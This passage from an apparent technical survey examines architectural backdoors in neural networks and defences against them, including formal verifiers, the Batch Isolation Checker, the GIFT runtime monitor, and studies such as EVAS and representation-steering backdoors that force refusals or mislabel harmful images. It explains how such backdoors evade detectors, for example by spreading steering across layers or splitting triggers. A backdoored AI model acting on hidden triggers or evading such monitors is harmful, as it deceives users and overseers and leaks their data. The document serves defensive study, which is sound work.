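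In one example, with error rates of 1%, the verifier needed 95 groups for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2. The test's formula gives a minimum of 95, so every group must have been safe for the digit 0. Larger groups are usually easier to prove safe, because one patch has to work on more images, but they also raise the share of groups that could be safe even if a trigger with a 90% success rate existed. With groups of ten, that share can reach 65%, and the minimum rises to 150 groups.

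The result is only partly a proof, because the verifier rules out every possible patch for each group of images, but extending this result to the whole test set relies on statistical inference.

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks that recognise handwritten digits, all trained on clean data. Forty-five had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 neurons each. The other six were larger, and the layer sizes of the largest fully connected one imply about 2.9 million parameters. In the first experiment, they left out the statistical test and used the first 100 test images, excluding those that a network misclassified or already assigned to the target class. For 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target class (89%), they proved that no 3×3 patch could make the network assign all the remaining images to the target class. These included all the combinations for the six larger networks, the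 largest of which took about four hours to verify per target class.

They ran the full method on only six of the small networks, the largest of which had about 50,000 parameters. With groups of five and a success rate of 90%, the method covered all ten target classes for three networks and nine for a fourth. Many of the other attempts reached the time limit of two or ten hours. In one network with no planted backdoor, the method found patches that worked at least 80% of the time for two target classes.

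Pham and Sun then poisoned the training data of 45 new networks with a white square as the trigger. The backdoor worked well enough in 33 of them, and the method recovered the exact square in all 33, in about 50 seconds on average. But they ran the search only on images where the square was known to fool the network, which made the task easier.

None of these networks contained an architectural backdoor. The method should still find the toy gate if its nine pixels form a square, because DeepPoly can bound the gate's ReLU like any other ReLU. A white patch at the corner position meets the conditions for every image, and running the model would confirm that the patch works.

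### The reach of current verifiers

Verifiers have improved considerably since then. The organisers of the yearly competition run all the tools on the same problems, with time limits and cloud computers of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN solved about 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on four of the benchmarks.

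| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cGAN, image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CORA, small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

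ACAS Xu has been a standard test since Reluplex. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and it didn't finish on some problems. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a time limit of just under two minutes per problem.

Childress and colleagues put the limit for formal verifiers at roughly ten million parameters, although their summary mentions tens of millions. The competition results contradict such a fixed limit. The tools solved 20 of the 21 cGAN problems, which used networks with up to 68 million parameters, although the total doesn't show how they did on the largest network. Another benchmark used VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points on the 24 main benchmarks. Each was worth at most 100 points, so it could not have scored above 2,300 without solving at least one VGGNet-16 problem, though it may have done so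 by finding a counterexample instead of a proof.

The cGAN networks are large, but only five numbers in their input can vary. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify if thousands of pixels can vary. One benchmark uses small-image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to make robustness proofs possible. The benchmark's designer gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on these classifiers, and it left about 5% unsolved overall and 14% for one network. He then selected 60 problems, favoring difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them in the competition.

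How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. Li and Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It increases the number of ReLUs that can be either on or off within the given set of inputs. They made it to produce better benchmarks, but an attacker who designs an architecture could use the same idea to obstruct a verifier.

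Verifying whole language models is still far out of reach. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, which share the basic design of language models, used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads because such models are difficult to verify. Childress and colleagues' practical conclusion therefore still holds for language models, even though parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty.

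For some architectural backdoors, the size of the model hardly affects verification. The toy gate reads raw pixels and has six operators, so once a defender has located it by static graph inspection, they can verify those six operators alone, even if the rest of the model has billions of parameters. This works less well if the detector reads from learned layers, because the verifier must then also calculate which values those layers can produce.

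None of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe concerns a backdoor. A patch property needs a condition on several runs of the same network, because one patch has to fool the network on several images. The competition's standard format for properties could not express such a condition until version 2.0, in 2026.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. This happened once with α,β-CROWN and 94 times with NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

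### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a model's output covers only the family of triggers the defender has described. Suppose an attacker scatters the toy gate's nine pixels so that no 3×3 patch covers more than three of them. In an image where the other six have a brightness of 0.2, a patch can raise s to at most 4.2, and the gate stays off. A verifier would correctly prove that no 3×3 patch works as a trigger in that image, even though the model still contains the backdoor.

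Pham and Sun suggest ways to cover more triggers. If the trigger has an unusual shape, the verifier can check a square patch large enough to contain it. A proof for the square also covers the trigger, but the bounds may become too loose to prove anything. If the trigger works on only one class, the verifier can use images from that class alone. It can also handle a pattern blended into the image at a known strength. Triggers that differ from image to image, such as realistic reflections, are much harder to describe mathematically, and Pham and Sun leave out the general case.

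Some backdoors fire without any change to the image. One of HiddenLayer's models replaces the answer "German shepherd" with "Pomeranian". If a defender checks whether the answer stays the same for all images similar to a photograph of a German shepherd, the verifier may well prove that it does, because the model labels them all "Pomeranian".

Proofs about which data can reach which output do not require a trigger family, because they follow connections in the graph instead of searching input values.

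The set S must also match the inputs that the deployed model receives. If the toy gate's threshold were 9.5 instead of 8.5, a verifier would prove that the gate never fires for brightness values between 0 and 1, since s cannot exceed 9. But if the deployed software let values of 1.1 through, s could reach 9.9 and the gate would fire. A defender can prevent this by limiting values to between 0 and 1 immediately before they enter the model.

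A proof applies only to the graph and weights that the verifier analysed. Retraining changes the weights, so it voids a proof about the model's output. A proof that the toy gate stays at zero remains valid after retraining, because the gate has no trainable weights. Neither proof covers a branch that a compiler adds later, as in the ImpNet attack.

Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed model rounds its results. The backdoor of Chen and colleagues depends on how compilation changes this rounding, so to rule out a backdoor like it, a verifier would have to account for the rounding in the compiled program.

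## Proving that users in a batch cannot affect each other

In batched inference, a server runs the model once on several users' requests together and sends each user their part of the result. This makes much better use of expensive hardware, but it also puts different users' data in the same tensors (arrays of numbers), usually with one row per user.

An architectural backdoor can break the separation between users in a batch. Tracing how data flows through the graph can prove that no such backdoor exists, even if its trigger is unknown.

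### Set, Get and Steer

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning security conference SaTML, built backdoors of this kind into language models. The attacker changes the model's graph before somebody deploys it, for example by publishing a converted copy of a popular model. Later, the attacker sends the server a request that contains the trigger. If another user's request is in the same batch, the backdoor can do one of three things:

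- "Set" overrides the victim's answer with the attacker's.
- "Get" copies the victim's answer to the attacker. The victim still receives the correct answer and has no reason to be suspicious.
- "Steer" changes the activations in the victim's part of the batch, which biases the answer in a direction the attacker has chosen.

Set and Get copy data directly, so they work whenever the trigger fires. Steer is less predictable because the model still writes the answer. Küchler and colleagues did not measure success rates for Set and Get. They tested Steer on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, trying seven choices of layer for each goal. The table gives the success rate for the best choice, with the unmodified model's rate in brackets.

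| Goal | Gemma | Qwen | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's prompt | 88% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
| Repeat the prompt while asking for context | 93% (8%) | 99% (6%) | 95% (5%) |
| Refuse to help | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Other layers often did much worse. For two of the layers, the threat appeared in only 3% of Gemma's answers, but an attacker can try every layer in advance and keep the best. The scoring was also lenient, since any answer containing the word "sorry" counted as a refusal. For the first two goals, success meant only that the prompt appeared in the answer. To read the prompt, the attacker would also need a way to obtain that answer, such as Get.

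These backdoors are small. Set and Get together add 19 operators to a Gemma graph that has more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a file of 5.7 gigabytes. The attacker cannot choose who shares their batch, which makes it hard to target a particular person, but they can still eavesdrop on whoever is in it.

### The property to prove

The defender wants to prove non-interference, which means that one user's input cannot affect another user's output. Let fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) be the output for user i in a batch of n requests. Non-interference requires

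fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) = fᵢ(x′₁, …, x′ₙ) whenever xᵢ = x′ᵢ

If a user sends the same request in two batches, the model must return the same answer whatever the other users send. A fuzzer can test this property on pairs of batches, but a model with a Get backdoor will pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. Küchler and colleagues therefore wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, which tries to prove the property for all batches by inspecting the graph statically.

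### Labels and shadow tensors

The checker labels the users in the batch 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every tensor in the graph, it creates a shadow tensor, which normally has the same shape but holds labels instead of data. Each entry records whose input might have influenced the number at the same position in the real tensor.

First, the checker fills in the shadow tensors of the model's inputs. The row with user 1's request gets label 1 throughout, and the row with user 2's request gets label 2. Weights and other constants get a neutral label because they don't depend on any user. The checker also records the label expected for each part of the output. It then goes through the graph one operator at a time and works out the labels of each result from the labels of the operator's inputs. Finally, it compares the output's labels with the expected ones. If user 1's part of the output carries any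 label except 1, the checker reports a possible leak.

Each operator needs a rule for its labels, but the rule is usually much simpler than the operator's arithmetic. ReLU treats every number separately, so its rule leaves the labels unchanged. Addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds. In matrix multiplication and convolution, each result gets the combined labels of all the numbers that contributed to it. Reshaping a tensor rearranges the labels in the same way as the data.

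Operators that pick or overwrite entries by their position need special rules. Suppose the graph calculates a row number from user 1's request and looks up that row. The result must carry the labels of every row the calculation could select. It must also carry label 1, because the choice of row reveals something about user 1's request even if the row belongs to someone else. Without label 1, an attacker could pass information through the choice of row instead of through copied data.

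### Why two labels are enough

The most obvious way to keep track of influence is to store the complete set of users behind every number. A batch of n users has 2ⁿ possible sets, which makes this expensive for large batches and large tensors. But the defender only has to know whether a number depends on no user, on one user or on several. Küchler and colleagues therefore store three items for each number: a set of flags F, the smallest label a and the largest label b. When an operator combines two numbers, the checker combines their triples as follows:

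(F, a, b) ⋆ (G, c, d) = (F ∪ G, min(a, c), max(b, d))

An ordinary input from user 1 has no flags and is written (∅, 1, 1), or (1, 1) for short. A constant has the triple (∅, +∞, −∞), and combining it with any other triple leaves that triple unchanged. For example, min(1, +∞) and max(1, −∞) are both 1. A number depends on one user if its smallest and largest labels are equal, and may depend on at least two if they differ. Combining inputs from users 1, 2 and 3 gives (1, 3), which doesn't show whether user 2 was involved, but this doesn't matter because (1, 3) is already a violation.

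The flag marks random numbers, which some models generate while they run. If a row number is the constant 1, the checker can pass on row 1's labels alone, but a random row number could select any row, so the checker has to combine the labels of all the rows.

### An example with two users

Two users send images to a classifier with a modified version of the toy gate. Let z₁ and z₂ be their ordinary scores for class t, and let g be the gate's output for user 1's image, which is zero unless the nine corner pixels are almost entirely white. User 2 receives z₂ as usual, but user 1 receives

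z₁ + g · z₂

Suppose z₁ is 3, z₂ is 8, and user 1's image has a grey corner. The checker uses only the labels in the third column, not the numbers in the second.

| Value | Number in this run | Smallest and largest label |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 3 | (1, 1) |
| z₂ | 8 | (2, 2) |
| g | 0 | (1, 1) |
| g · z₂ | 0 | (1, 2) |
| z₁ + g · z₂ | 3 | (1, 2) |

The multiplication combines (1, 1) with (2, 2). The product gets the label (1, 2), because 1 is the smaller number and 2 the larger. The addition then combines this with (1, 1), which gives (1, 2) again. User 1's output should have the label (1, 1), so the checker reports a leak.

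Someone who ran the model on these two images would see nothing wrong, because user 1's score is 3 with or without the extra operators. If user 1's image had a white corner, g would be 0.5, and the score would be 7 and would depend on user 2's image. The checker assigns the same labels in both cases, so it finds the leak without calculating g or trying to make the gate fire.

Could later operators hide the leak by turning (1, 2) back into a single label? A mixed label has a smaller than b. Combining it with any other label (c, d) can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum:

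min(a, c) ≤ a < b ≤ max(b, d)

The smallest label is still below the largest, so the result is mixed too. Every number an operator calculates from a mixed number is mixed, all the way to the output.

This makes the proof independent of the trigger, which could be a password, a pattern too rare for any search to find, or a condition whose parts are spread over the whole model. The attack can work only if the graph contains a route from one user's input to another user's output, and the labels follow that route whether or not the trigger is present. Retraining does not normally affect the proof either, because the weights have the neutral label whatever their values. It would matter only if it changed a constant whose value the checker had relied on, such as a row number.

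Küchler and colleagues write that the checker detects their own attacks by construction, and they did not run a separate detection experiment. Their argument is convincing if every operator's rule is correct and the software implements it correctly. The checker's source code is public, so others can examine the rules.

### The survey of 1,680 models

Küchler and colleagues tested the checker on real models from the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face. In May 2025, the collection had 546 repositories, 519 of them with suitable licences. Many repositories offered the same model in several number formats, and the researchers kept the 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions. This left 1,680 files, totalling about a terabyte.

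| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved isolated | 361 | 21.5% |
| Leak between users | 269 | 16.0% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 62.5% |

The checker could reach a verdict on a file only if the file met several conditions. It had to pass ONNX's own validity check. All its tensor sizes had to be fixed in advance, which excludes models whose tensor sizes depend on the data, such as a detector that returns one row for each object it finds. The model had to process requests in batches, and the researchers had to know which dimension of each input and output separated the users. They chose default dimensions based on the input names and checked special cases by hand. The checker also needed a rule for every operator in the graph, so a single unsupported operator prevented a verdict.

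A missing verdict is therefore not evidence for or against a backdoor. Küchler and colleagues expect fewer problems when a company checks a model it is about to deploy, because the company's engineers know the input sizes and the batch dimension. Knowing these would not help with unsupported operators or with tensor sizes that depend on the data.

The most complex analysis took less than 30 minutes on a rented server with 32 virtual processors and no graphics card. Models with leaks took longer to check, mainly because the checker recorded every violation instead of stopping at the first.

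### An accidental leak

Küchler and colleagues traced the leaks in the 269 files to a standard operator, DynamicQuantizeLinear. Quantization stores numbers in a less precise format to save memory and time. This operator converts them to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and chooses the step between neighbouring values while the model runs. ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* gives the formula for the step:

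scale = (max(0, max(x)) − min(0, min(x))) / 255

The maximum and minimum cover the whole tensor x, including every user's row. Suppose user 1 has the value 0.503 and the numbers in the batch range from 0 to 1. The scale is 1/255, and user 1's value is rounded to about 0.502. If user 2's row contains a 10, the scale becomes 10/255 and user 1's value is rounded to about 0.510. User 2 has changed user 1's calculation, although nobody intended this. In the shadow tensor, taking the maximum over both rows produces the label (1, 2), and the scale then passes this label to every number in the tensor.

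The 16% is not an estimate of the share of deployed models with this problem, because the researchers deliberately selected 8-bit files, the format in which this operator appears, and many files came from the same repositories.

The survey does not establish whether any of the 269 models also contains a deliberate backdoor. Once quantization mixes the labels, they stay mixed, so a deliberate leak later in the model would not change the checker's result. A defender could replace the quantization operator with one that keeps users' data separate and run the checker again.

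Küchler and colleagues thought that the quantization leak might be difficult to exploit. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit it under favourable conditions. In the experiments with language models, the attacker shared a batch with one victim and saw only the probability of the model's most likely next token in the attacker's own text. The attacker could recover the victim's text one token at a time by comparing this probability with those produced by different guesses at the victim's token.

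In runs that finished within four hours, the attack recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in texts of up to 20 tokens. For a model of children's stories, all 100 runs finished on its usual kind of text, but only 12 finished on Wikipedia text. For two general-purpose models, 96 and 88 out of 100 runs finished on Wikipedia text. With images of handwritten digits, the attacker could usually identify the victim's exact image if it was in a known collection. Otherwise, the attacker guessed the digit correctly in 10% to 16% of cases, hardly better than chance.

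The largest language model in these tests had 135 million parameters, and every batch contained only two requests. Outputs from commercial services also vary more. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a hosted Llama model 20 times and requested no randomness, the probabilities still varied, whereas their attack involves matching probabilities to within a millionth. They did not demonstrate the attack on a live service.

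Even so, the same kind of quantization is the default in one mode of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and in some ONNX Runtime and PyTorch functions. Calculating a separate scale for each token removes the leak and would also satisfy the checker's rules, since all the numbers for one token come from the same user. Many serving programs already do this because it is more accurate and can be faster.

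### Conditions and false alarms

The checker's result holds for one fixed set of input sizes. An attacker could design a backdoor that activates only when the batch contains, say, exactly seven requests. A proof for batches of eight would not rule this out, so the server's operator has to check every size the server accepts, or pad all requests to sizes that have passed.

The checker can also raise false alarms, because its rules track possible rather than actual influence. If a graph gives user 1 the value z₁ + (z₂ − z₂), the result is always z₁, but the subtraction still has the label (2, 2) and the sum gets the mixed label (1, 2). A more precise analysis could recognise that the two terms cancel, but for complicated expressions it would quickly run into the same hard problems as solver-based verifiers. An engineer who gets an unexpected warning has to trace the mixed label back to the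 operator where it first appeared.

The proof covers only the graph. Küchler and colleagues assume that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, so the checker would not detect a branch added during compilation. They also assume that the server returns each result to the right person and keeps users' stored data separate between runs of the model.

Even a system without a backdoor can slightly violate the non-interference equation, because batch size can affect rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same prompt can produce different answers depending on how many other requests arrive with it. According to *CoRun* (2026), several serving systems can now prevent this by changing their kernels, the programs that carry out operators on a graphics card, to always add numbers in the same order. The checker cannot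 detect the problem because it occurs below the level of the graph.

The proof also doesn't cover timing or power consumption. In a mixture-of-experts model, the server has to run more experts if a victim's token needs ones that the rest of the batch does not. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) investigates whether this extra work shows up in the running time and power use. Such a leak could exist even if every output value depended only on its own user's input.

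### Tracking ownership while the model runs

The server software that the checker trusts is a realistic target. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, used a known vulnerability in an older version of vLLM to make it give every request in a batch the first user's stored data. When they sent one greeting from "Alice" and one from "Bob", both received a reply addressed to Alice. The attack did not alter the model, so a proof about the graph would have remained valid but would not have protected either user.

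Their system, GIFT, applies a similar idea to labels while the server is running. A small trusted program, the monitor, controls the graphics cards and records which user owns each section of the cards' memory. The rest of the serving software handles users' text only in encrypted form. Before a kernel starts, the monitor uses a rule for that kernel to work out who will own the result. If the kernel would mix two users' data, the monitor blocks it.

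Shi and colleagues wrote rules, partly by hand, for 29 families of kernels, enough for the common language models that vLLM and a second serving program support. They used a program analysis tool to check the rules against the kernels' code. GIFT reduced the number of requests the server could process by up to about 5%, and a version that also protects users from the cloud provider reduced it by up to 10.7%.

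The two tools therefore suit different threats. The Batch Isolation Checker runs once, before deployment, and adds no computation to each answer, but it relies on the serving software not being compromised. GIFT can stop a compromised server from mixing users' data, but it slows the service and needs a trusted monitor. When a kernel's source code is unavailable, GIFT's rules for it have to come from observing its behaviour, which may miss a flow of data. Neither tool covers timing and similar channels.

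### Backdoors that affect only the attacker's own answer

Most of the architectural backdoors described so far do not involve a second user at all. In the original toy gate, a white corner in user 1's image raises user 1's own score for class t:

z₁ + M · g

Both z₁ and g have the label (1, 1), and the constant M is neutral, so the sum has the label (1, 1), as required. The checker therefore accepts the model.

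Better rules could not close this gap, because a classifier's answer is supposed to depend on the image and non-interference does not restrict how. A driver who puts a sticker next to a licence plate changes only the reading of that plate. A trigger phrase that stops a language model from refusing an attacker's harmful requests changes only the responses to that attacker. In both cases, each output depends only on its own user's input, as it would in a clean model. To rule out such a backdoor, the defender needs a solver-based proof for a specified set of inputs.

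## Experiments with triggers that are distributed or conditional

Path searches and solver-based proofs work best on a backdoor like the toy gate, which has one branch and one condition. An attacker might evade them by using no separate branch, merging the trigger detector with the ordinary layers, or requiring a second condition that the defender's tests do not meet. Researchers have tested versions of these ideas against several defences, but none of the experiments below ran an automated graph inspector, so any claim that these backdoors escape graph inspection rests on reasoning alone.

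### No separate branch

In neural architecture search, a program compares many possible network designs and selects a promising one. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues presented EVAS, an attack that makes this search select a design that is unusually easy to exploit. Each design in their search space had six connections, and each connection could be one of five standard options (two sizes of convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing), which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. The selected design therefore consists entirely of parts that ordinary image classifiers use.

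In EVAS, the attacker trains a second network, the trigger generator, to alter each image in a different way so that the classifier chooses the target class. The classifier's design contains no purpose-built trigger detector. To find a suitable design, EVAS attaches an untrained generator to an untrained classifier and uses the gradients to estimate how easily the generator could learn to control the classifier. Across 900 random designs, this estimate was strongly related to the attack success rate but only weakly to ordinary accuracy, so an owner who tests only accuracy gets no warning.

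Pang and colleagues compared one EVAS design against ResNet18 and two random designs. They trained each classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images and then fitted a generator to it. In a harder test, they kept the generator and retrained the classifier from new random weights.

| Design | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success, generator fitted to this classifier | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
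| EVAS | 94.3% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ResNet18 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 31.2% |
| Random 1 | 91.9% | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| Random 2 | 92.1% | 47.0% | 45.0% |

The last column is closer to the real threat, because an attacker who only publishes a design may never see the victim's weights. The EVAS design clearly leads in that column. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it led ResNet18 by a small margin, 49.5% to 44.4%.

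A generator fitted to an unmodified ResNet18 succeeded in 60% of cases, so the EVAS design may be an unusually vulnerable classifier rather than one with a hidden mechanism. Childress and colleagues write that EVAS selects designs with a dormant "shortcut" subgraph, but Pang and colleagues offer shortcuts only as a hypothesis and leave the cause to future work.

Pang and colleagues tested three defences against EVAS, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Neural Cleanse, which looks for one small trigger per class, gave the target classes anomaly scores between 0.6 and 0.9, well below its alarm threshold of 2. STRIP, which mixes each incoming image with a clean one and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously confident, did no better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51. Both failures are expected, because the methods rely on a trigger that works on many images and EVAS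 does not have one.

Fine-pruning, which removes rarely active neurons and then retrains briefly, lowered the success rate from 81.5% to 72.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.8% to 32.6% on ImageNet16, a collection of very small photographs. The paper states that pruning affected EVAS even less than ResNet18, but in percentage points this is true only on CIFAR-100.

A graph diff is of limited use here because the defender has no clean version of the design to compare against. A diff against another design from the same search space would show only a few different choices of legitimate operators. A diff can still confirm that the exporter and the compiler added nothing to the design. A company that ran the search itself could also rerun it with a trusted copy of the software and the same settings and random seed. If the second run selects a different design, somebody may have changed how the search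 scores its candidates.

Altering the design slightly is a more promising response. The paper's appendix gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for 32 related designs, whose five convolutions each have one of two sizes. The most vulnerable design reached 87.1%. Changing the size of any one of its convolutions lowered the rate to between 48.5% and 59.9%, roughly ResNet18's level or lower, while accuracy stayed above 92%. A defender could therefore change one operator in a design of unknown origin and train the result from scratch. Nobody has tested this as a defence, and the paper gives only one figure for each design, so chance could explain part of the difference.

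The defender would also have to check the training data. When Pang and colleagues let the attacker add triggered images to the fine-tuning data, a 0.01% share was enough to raise the success rate to as much as 100%.

### A signal that merges with the ordinary layers

The backdoor in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (July 2026) has a trigger detector made of a few fixed operators that check the input tokens. If they find the trigger, the graph adds a fixed vector to the activations of one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the model. The attacker calculates this vector beforehand as the average difference between two kinds of input, such as questions the model refuses and questions it answers. The shifted activations then pass through the model's ordinary layers, so the payload has no separate path to the output.

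| Attacker's goal | Model | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless questions about images | Qwen3-VL | 100% |
| Refuse harmless questions about images | LLaVA | 98.7% and 99.8% on two data sets |
| Call harmful images harmless | Qwen3-VL, LLaVA | 100% |
| Call other makes of car BMWs | Qwen3-VL, LLaVA | 99.1% and 99.8% |
| Add violence to generated images | Three image generators | 27% to 100% of images, up from 0.4% or less |
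| Show women first in an image search | BLIP | 65.1% of first results, up from 15.2% |

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues report that the question-answering models were as accurate as the originals when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, the correct image came first in 11.7% of image searches, down from 34.8%.

Some of these triggers were common words. The refusal backdoor responded to "image", a word people often use when asking about a picture, so a defender's ordinary test questions could set it off. An attacker can easily avoid this with a rarer trigger. For the image generators, the researchers used a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o", which an ordinary test set would hardly ever contain.

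The abstract describes a defence that inspects the model's executable logic, but the researchers tested one that monitors activations while the model runs. This defence measures the cosine similarity between the activations of each pair of neighbouring layers, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and smaller otherwise. An anomaly detector learns the usual sequence of these similarities from clean inputs. An input that makes the model add the steering vector should produce an unusual sequence.

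For Qwen3-VL, the detector flagged all 500 triggered questions and 2.6% of clean ones. For BLIP, it flagged 1,386 of 1,500 triggered searches (92.4%) and 9.9% of clean ones. In 499 of the 500 Qwen3-VL cases, the trigger was the word that contributed most to the alarm, so a defender can use an alarm to identify the trigger. Deleting the word that contributed most cleared 491 of the 500 alarms.

False alarms would still be a burden in a busy service. If one question in 10,000 contained the trigger, the Qwen3-VL detector would raise about 260 false alarms for each real one. The experiment also seems to lack an important control. The clean inputs did not contain the trigger, and the paper does not describe running the triggered inputs through an unmodified model. A Cyrillic letter in an English word could produce unusual activations even in a clean model, so the odd spelling, not the backdoor,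 may have caused some of the alarms.

Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken the signal by dividing the steering over several layers. They did not try this, but a small calculation shows why it might work. Suppose the activations form a vector of length 10, and the backdoor adds a vector of length 5 at a right angle to it. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after is

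10 / √(10² + 5²) ≈ 0.894

If ten layers each add a tenth of the steering vector, the total shift is the same, but the similarity between neighbouring layers never falls below 0.998. This calculation ignores what the ordinary layers do in between. The defender could compare layers that are further apart, since the similarity between the first and last vectors is only 0.894. But ordinary computation also changes the activations more over ten layers than over one, so the detector would have to find the shift among larger normal differences.

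The tested version should be easier to detect by graph inspection. The backdoor adds about 20 lines to a published file of model code, and a diff against the official release would show them. The looser path search, which looks for raw input in late layers, should also find it, but nobody ran either check.

### Noise as a payload

Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, disguised their payload as random noise, which developers sometimes add to a network during training to make it more robust. Their module adds a little noise to a layer's output on every input and much more when the text contains a trigger word, which makes the model's predictions close to random. They added the module to BERT and DistilBERT, two older language models that sort texts into categories, and to a small model trained from scratch.

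In the small model, Miah and Bi put the module in one of three places or in all three. Using all three is the closest their experiments come to distributing the backdoor, but the paper describes the module as a complete unit with its own trigger detector, so the model contains three copies rather than one detector split into harmless-looking parts. Deleting one copy leaves two in place, though having three also gives an inspector more chances to find the mechanism.

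The results do not reliably show whether three copies work better than one. On AG News, a collection of news reports in four categories, nearly all the accuracies for this model are multiples of 1/13, such as 84.6%, 92.3% and 30.8%. This suggests that they come from only 13 texts, although the validation set contains 19,140. One backdoored model scored 100% on clean texts, compared with 84.6% for the clean model.

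The BERT results appear more solid. Accuracy on clean texts stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of the clean model's. In three fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor remained effective after training on a new data set, while a backdoor from poisoned data largely disappeared.

Miah and Bi tested two defences that try to remove trigger words from the input. ONION deletes words that make a text less natural, and BDDR looks for words whose removal changes the model's output probabilities. The table shows accuracy on triggered texts, so a higher number means a better defence.

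| Data set | Categories | No defence (BERT) | ONION | BDDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 6 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 21.9% |
| AG News | 4 | 34.1% | 81.8% | 34.6% |
| Financial News | 20 | 9.3% | 54.8% | 8.4% |
| SST-2, film reviews | 2 | 54.4% | 73.6% | 55.6% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 2 | 60.9% | 85.0% | 59.4% |

BDDR had practically no effect, which shows that the backdoor can evade it. Because the model guesses at random, its probabilities change whichever word BDDR removes, and the real trigger does not stand out. ONION restored much of the lost accuracy. The paper calls ONION's effect on Emotion and Financial News slight, although accuracy on Financial News rose from 9.3% to 54.8%.

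Childress and colleagues cite this work as evidence that attackers can evade trigger inversion. The paper's main text reports no test of trigger inversion, so this is another argument without experimental support.

A much simpler test should expose the module. A defender could run each clean text several times and check whether the answers vary, without knowing the trigger. A classifier normally gives the same answer every time, which means an entropy of exactly zero. When Miah and Bi ran their backdoored models repeatedly on each text, BERT's average entropy on clean Emotion texts was 0.04 bits. For exported graphs, an even simpler rule would be to reject any classifier that generates random numbers while making predictions. Neither test appears in the paper, and an attacker could get around both with a fixed payload like the steering vector.

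### How strong is the case against graph inspection?

Childress and colleagues write that graph diffs and activation clustering "frequently fail" against distributed triggers because every fragment uses normal activations. Their only citation for this is the paper that introduced activation clustering, a method that groups a model's activations to find poisoned training data. The explanation fits that method but not graph diffs, which compare operators and connections rather than activations.

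One of their own examples suggests the opposite. They list the Set, Get and Steer backdoors of Küchler and colleagues as distributed triggers, but the Batch Isolation Checker detects these by tracing every route through the graph, so splitting the trigger detector into more parts would not hide the mixed labels. The checker does not detect backdoors that affect only the attacker's own output. Childress and colleagues call for "holistic graph analysis" of these but do not test a tool that performs it.

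Such a tool would have to connect fragments that look harmless on their own. Suppose an attacker divides the toy gate's nine pixels into three groups, checks each group at a different layer, and activates the payload only if all three checks succeed. A tool that judges each check separately would find three small calculations, each on a few pixels. A joint analysis would start where their results are combined and trace back everything that influences that point, which would recover all nine pixels and the full condition. This is harder if the partial results pass through learned layers before they are combined, as on the interleaved paths of Langford and colleagues.

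Stricter rules for architectures could make this easier. A company might let raw tokens enter only the padding mask calculation and the embedding layer, which turns them into vectors. The vision-language backdoor breaks this rule because raw tokens also reach a later layer. The three pixel checks would break a similar rule that lets raw pixels enter only the first convolution. EVAS would satisfy both rules. No published test shows how many legitimate models would break them.

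### Two conditions that must hold together

Many companies download a large pretrained model, the backbone, and adapt it to their own task. In visual prompt learning, they leave the backbone's weights unchanged and train only the prompt, a pattern of pixels that they add to every image, for example as a border. With the prompt, a backbone trained on ImageNet can sort images into the company's own categories.

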